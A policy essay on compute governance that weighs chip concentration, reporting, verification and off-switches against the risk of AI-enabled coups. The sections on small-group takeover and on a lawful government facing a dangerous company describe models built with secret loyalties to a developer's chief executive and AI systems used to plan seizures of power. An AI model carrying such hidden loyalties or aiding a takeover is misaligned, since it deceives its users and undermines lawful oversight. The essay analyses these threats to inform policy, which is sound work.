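Without registries, off-switches, identity checks and training licences, a cloud company could still close a customer's account, Nvidia could still choose its buyers, and police could still enter a data centre with a warrant. A government could also order a company to withdraw a model, as the US government did with Fable 5. The realistic alternative to compute controls is therefore that the owners of chips decide who uses them, under pressure from whichever government has power over those owners.

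There are few such owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about a quarter, the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips. The other four therefore had about 46 per cent between them, so Google and the three largest of those must have owned nearly 60 per cent.

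Chip design is slightly less concentrated than it used to be. Google's own chips, called TPUs, provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of the world total. Nvidia's chips probably account for around 60 per cent. But TSMC makes chips for both companies, and it had about 70 per cent of contract chipmakers' revenue in 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce. In cloud services, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60 per cent of the market late that year, according to Synergy Research Group.

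Newcomers will find it hard to catch up. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to a Tom's Hardware count after their first-quarter results. Not all of that is for AI chips, but very few governments could spend even half as much.

US export controls were in force throughout this period, so these figures don't quite describe an uncontrolled market. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total, and their share has fallen over time, probably partly because of the controls. Compute governance may therefore have caused some of the growing concentration in American hands. Epoch AI's estimates also leave out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

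More organisations use computing power than own it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. However, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, so this wide use depends on the consent of a few owners.

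### How a small group could take power

Even dictators have needed many people to obey them. In August 1991, Soviet officials who had detained President Gorbachev ordered an attack on the Russian parliament building. The commanders balked, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a leader replace soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, with machines that don't. They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could openly staff an army or ministry with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could give its models a secret loyalty, so that systems it sold to the government would later serve the developer's chief executive. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into other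 people's computers.

Computing power limits how many of these AI workers somebody can run. Suppose one H100 could run one system that worked as fast as an office worker. The system could work all 168 hours of the week, about as much as four people working 40 hours each. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents would then do the work of about 20 million people, roughly ten times the civilian staff of the US federal government. The calculation shows why supporters worry about who owns the chips, although today's systems can't replace a whole civil service and Google needs most of its chips for its customers.

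They conclude that outsiders should be able to see large training runs and deployments. Someone plotting to seize power would then find it harder to train a model in secret, or to move a million chips from paying customers to an unexplained project.

This last step is weaker than the others. Computing records show how large a project is, but not whom the finished model obeys. Finding that out would require testing the model for hidden loyalties, and such tests are still immature. The argument also supports only reporting, inspection and verification, which is less than some people who use it want. None of these measures requires giving an official a switch that can turn off other people's chips.

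### Whether governments would step in anyway

Aarne and Petrie add that nobody is likely to build anything as ambitious as FlexHEG unless major governments come to see AI as comparable to nuclear technology. Governments that believed this would impose some kind of oversight whatever tools engineers had prepared. Aarne and Petrie think FlexHEG would make that oversight more private, more open and less dependent on a single country than it would otherwise be.

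The first half of this is persuasive, since the US government used export rules against Fable 5 without waiting for a better instrument.

But a well-designed control may not replace the crude ones, since officials could use both. A government that was only mildly worried might also use a precise, easy-to-use control where it would have hesitated to close a data centre, for the same reason that selective switches are easier to abuse than universal ones. The claim is a good argument for researching safer designs now, but it supports installing them only if a government is already frightened enough to use the crude controls.

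### The case against central control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the opposing case in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He is writing mainly about a worldwide regulator and about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that preventing catastrophe might require global surveillance.

He also objects on practical grounds that states would cheat or refuse to join. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and immediately began a huge secret programme to make them. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning landmines. He asks who would set up, pay for and run a system that watched research everywhere. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports that he expects stopping unlicensed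 developers to require "Orwellian" surveillance.

Thierer's deeper objection is that controls could replace one danger with another, which he calls risk substitution. Watching scientists closely enough to prevent a disaster would give a state the means to repress everyone, and he quotes an analyst's warning that "global totalitarianism is its own existential risk". This surveillance would also discourage useful work, because researchers would fear for their trade secrets and their standing with the officials who monitored them. *New Report Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk* (2023) gives the example of Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that human life would probably end within the century unless one government held all the major weapons. His prediction was wrong, and Thierer is glad nobody took his advice.

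But surviving the Cold War doesn't prove that the danger was small. Parts of the 2023 study are also out of date. Thierer wrote that material costs would not constrain the spread of AI and that people could do AI research at home. That is true of running or adapting a small published model, but companies planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars evidently don't think it is true of frontier models. Because frontier training is so expensive, a regulator interested only in that training could inspect a few dozen sites and leave most scientists alone, at least until cheaper computing brought smaller projects over its threshold.

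Critics make two further arguments that don't depend on how a global regulator would behave. The first is that spreading computing power widely restrains everyone who has it. If a company with 15 per cent of the supply tried to take over a country, the holders of the other 85 per cent could use theirs to find the company's hackers, answer its propaganda and repair the damage. This works only if they have models of similar quality and their cloud providers are not part of the plot.

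The other objection is about who would end up in charge. A compute control needs an operator with legal authority, technical staff and good security. The government of a major power, advised by the leading AI companies, fits that description, but these are also the groups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider capable of an AI-enabled coup. People who want power will also seek the job of running the control. Supporters can't answer this objection by pointing out how dangerous a coup would be, because the objection is based on that same danger.

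### Countries with few advanced chips

In both arguments, most countries appear only as customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a study by Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wú and Zoe Hawkins that divides countries into three groups. The "Compute North" has cloud chips suited to training models, the "Compute South" has chips suited only to running finished models, and the "Compute Desert" has neither. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with AI chips, while all other countries combined had 52.

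Even without controls, a country with little AI computing power of its own has little independence. Its companies rent computing power from foreign firms that answer to foreign governments. They can also download published models and run small ones on ordinary servers. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that using somebody else's model cheaply doesn't give a country the ability to train its own, and that a country relying on a foreign company's online service is still dependent, just in a different way.

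Controls could easily make this worse. If they also restricted published models, these countries would lose their best substitute for chips. Some users would turn to smugglers or unsupervised providers. In an American case described in the paper, a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months.

An agreement between the major powers could also give weaker countries protection they now lack. Aarne and Petrie discuss "sovereignty guarantees", under which a leading state would keep developing AI but let others verify that it had not deployed systems that could overwhelm them. They suggest, very tentatively, that inspectors might even confirm that military drones had been trained to refuse offensive missions. They also recognize that a country that accepted such a promise and let the leader race ahead might be far too weak to enforce it when somebody invented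 a weapon the promise didn't cover. A weak country might do better to bargain for limits on the leader earlier, while it still had leverage.

### A lawful government and a dangerous company

Suppose a large AI company trains a model that is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive and sells it to several ministries. Identity checks on cloud customers would not detect this, because the company uses its own data centres. Location checks would also miss it, since every chip is where it should be.

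A duty to report large training runs would help, if the reports came often enough. With 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent efficiency, the company could perform 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or 29 days

An annual report might arrive eleven months after a model was finished. Inspectors would also need to test the model, and verification could then show that the ministries were running the version the inspectors had tested. If the inspectors found a problem, the government could send the police, and an off-switch would mainly make the response somewhat faster.

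Controls help in this case if officials can understand what they see and are willing to act on it. A regulator that depended on the company for expertise might fail to detect the plot, or might strengthen the company by licensing it and refusing its competitors.

### A government that wants to stay in power

Suppose the plotter is a president who intends to ignore an election. Even without compute controls, he could put pressure on five American companies that own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Many of their data centres are abroad, but most of their executives are in the United States.

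Controls would add less to his power over those five than to his power over the other 29 per cent, which is the computing most likely to escape his control otherwise. It belongs to a much larger number of companies, universities and foreign owners. He might not know who they all are, and he couldn't telephone them all. A registry would identify them, and operating licences would let him shut down the ones within his reach.

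A university cluster could help journalists check the president's claims or help election officials defend their systems against his hackers, though it couldn't stop an army. Losing that help would matter most in a close contest.

Outside monitoring could still help here if it covered the government's own data centres. A legislature that knew the president had moved 200,000 chips to a project run by his private office would have some warning. But a president planning a coup would insist on the usual exemption for the armed forces. Controls that cover everyone except the government therefore do harm in this case, and off-switches do the most harm.

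### A coalition and one of its members

In the last case, several states have agreed to limit dangerous AI projects and one of them cheats. The result depends heavily on how much computing power the cheater has. If verification reveals that a member with 5 per cent of the coalition's computing power has broken the agreement, the others can respond with the remaining 95 per cent. But the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance, three times as much as all other countries combined, so if it were caught cheating, the others might be unable to do anything about it.

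Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would become unstable if a member could cheat and win a decisive advantage before anyone reacted. With nearly continuous checks, that member might have only hours, and in 2025 they didn't find it plausible that anyone could win such an advantage that quickly. Rules enforced inside the chips are riskier, because the honest members' chips would stay locked even if another member cheated.

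Smuggled chips have a limited effect on this balance. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, which is about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. That many chips wouldn't make China the leader, although 100,000 H100s in one place could train a very large model in a month.

Verification therefore helps a coalition whose members are fairly evenly matched. It helps much less when one member is dominant, and shared off-switches could leave the honest members worse off than they would be with no agreement.

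### How likely each danger is

Anyone who has to choose a policy doesn't know in advance which of these cases will occur. A simple comparison shows what the choice depends on. Let *F* be the chance that a company or another private group seizes power without controls, and *G* the chance that the government does. If controls cut the first by a fraction *r* and raise the second by a fraction *s*, they reduce the total danger when

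*r* × *F* > *s* × *G*

Suppose the company's chance, *F*, is 1 per cent and the government's, *G*, is 2 per cent. Both figures are illustrative guesses. If reporting and verification halve the company's chance and raise the government's by a tenth, they remove 0.5 percentage points of risk and add 0.2, so they are worth having even though the government was already the greater danger. Adding off-switches might cut the company's chance by 60 per cent and raise the government's by half, which would remove 0.6 points and add 1, increasing the total risk.

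Much of the dispute between Thierer and the supporters of controls is about *F* and *G*, which nobody can measure. People can reasonably give different answers for different countries. It is easier to reason about which control to use, because the damage from an off-switch in the wrong hands is fairly predictable.

*G* also has to describe a future government, because at least one American presidential election would take place before new controls inside chips were widespread. The officials who ordered the controls could not know who would operate them. Waiting to find out could make the controls less workable, since they depend on chipmaking being concentrated, and Ansari expects that concentration to weaken over a similar period.
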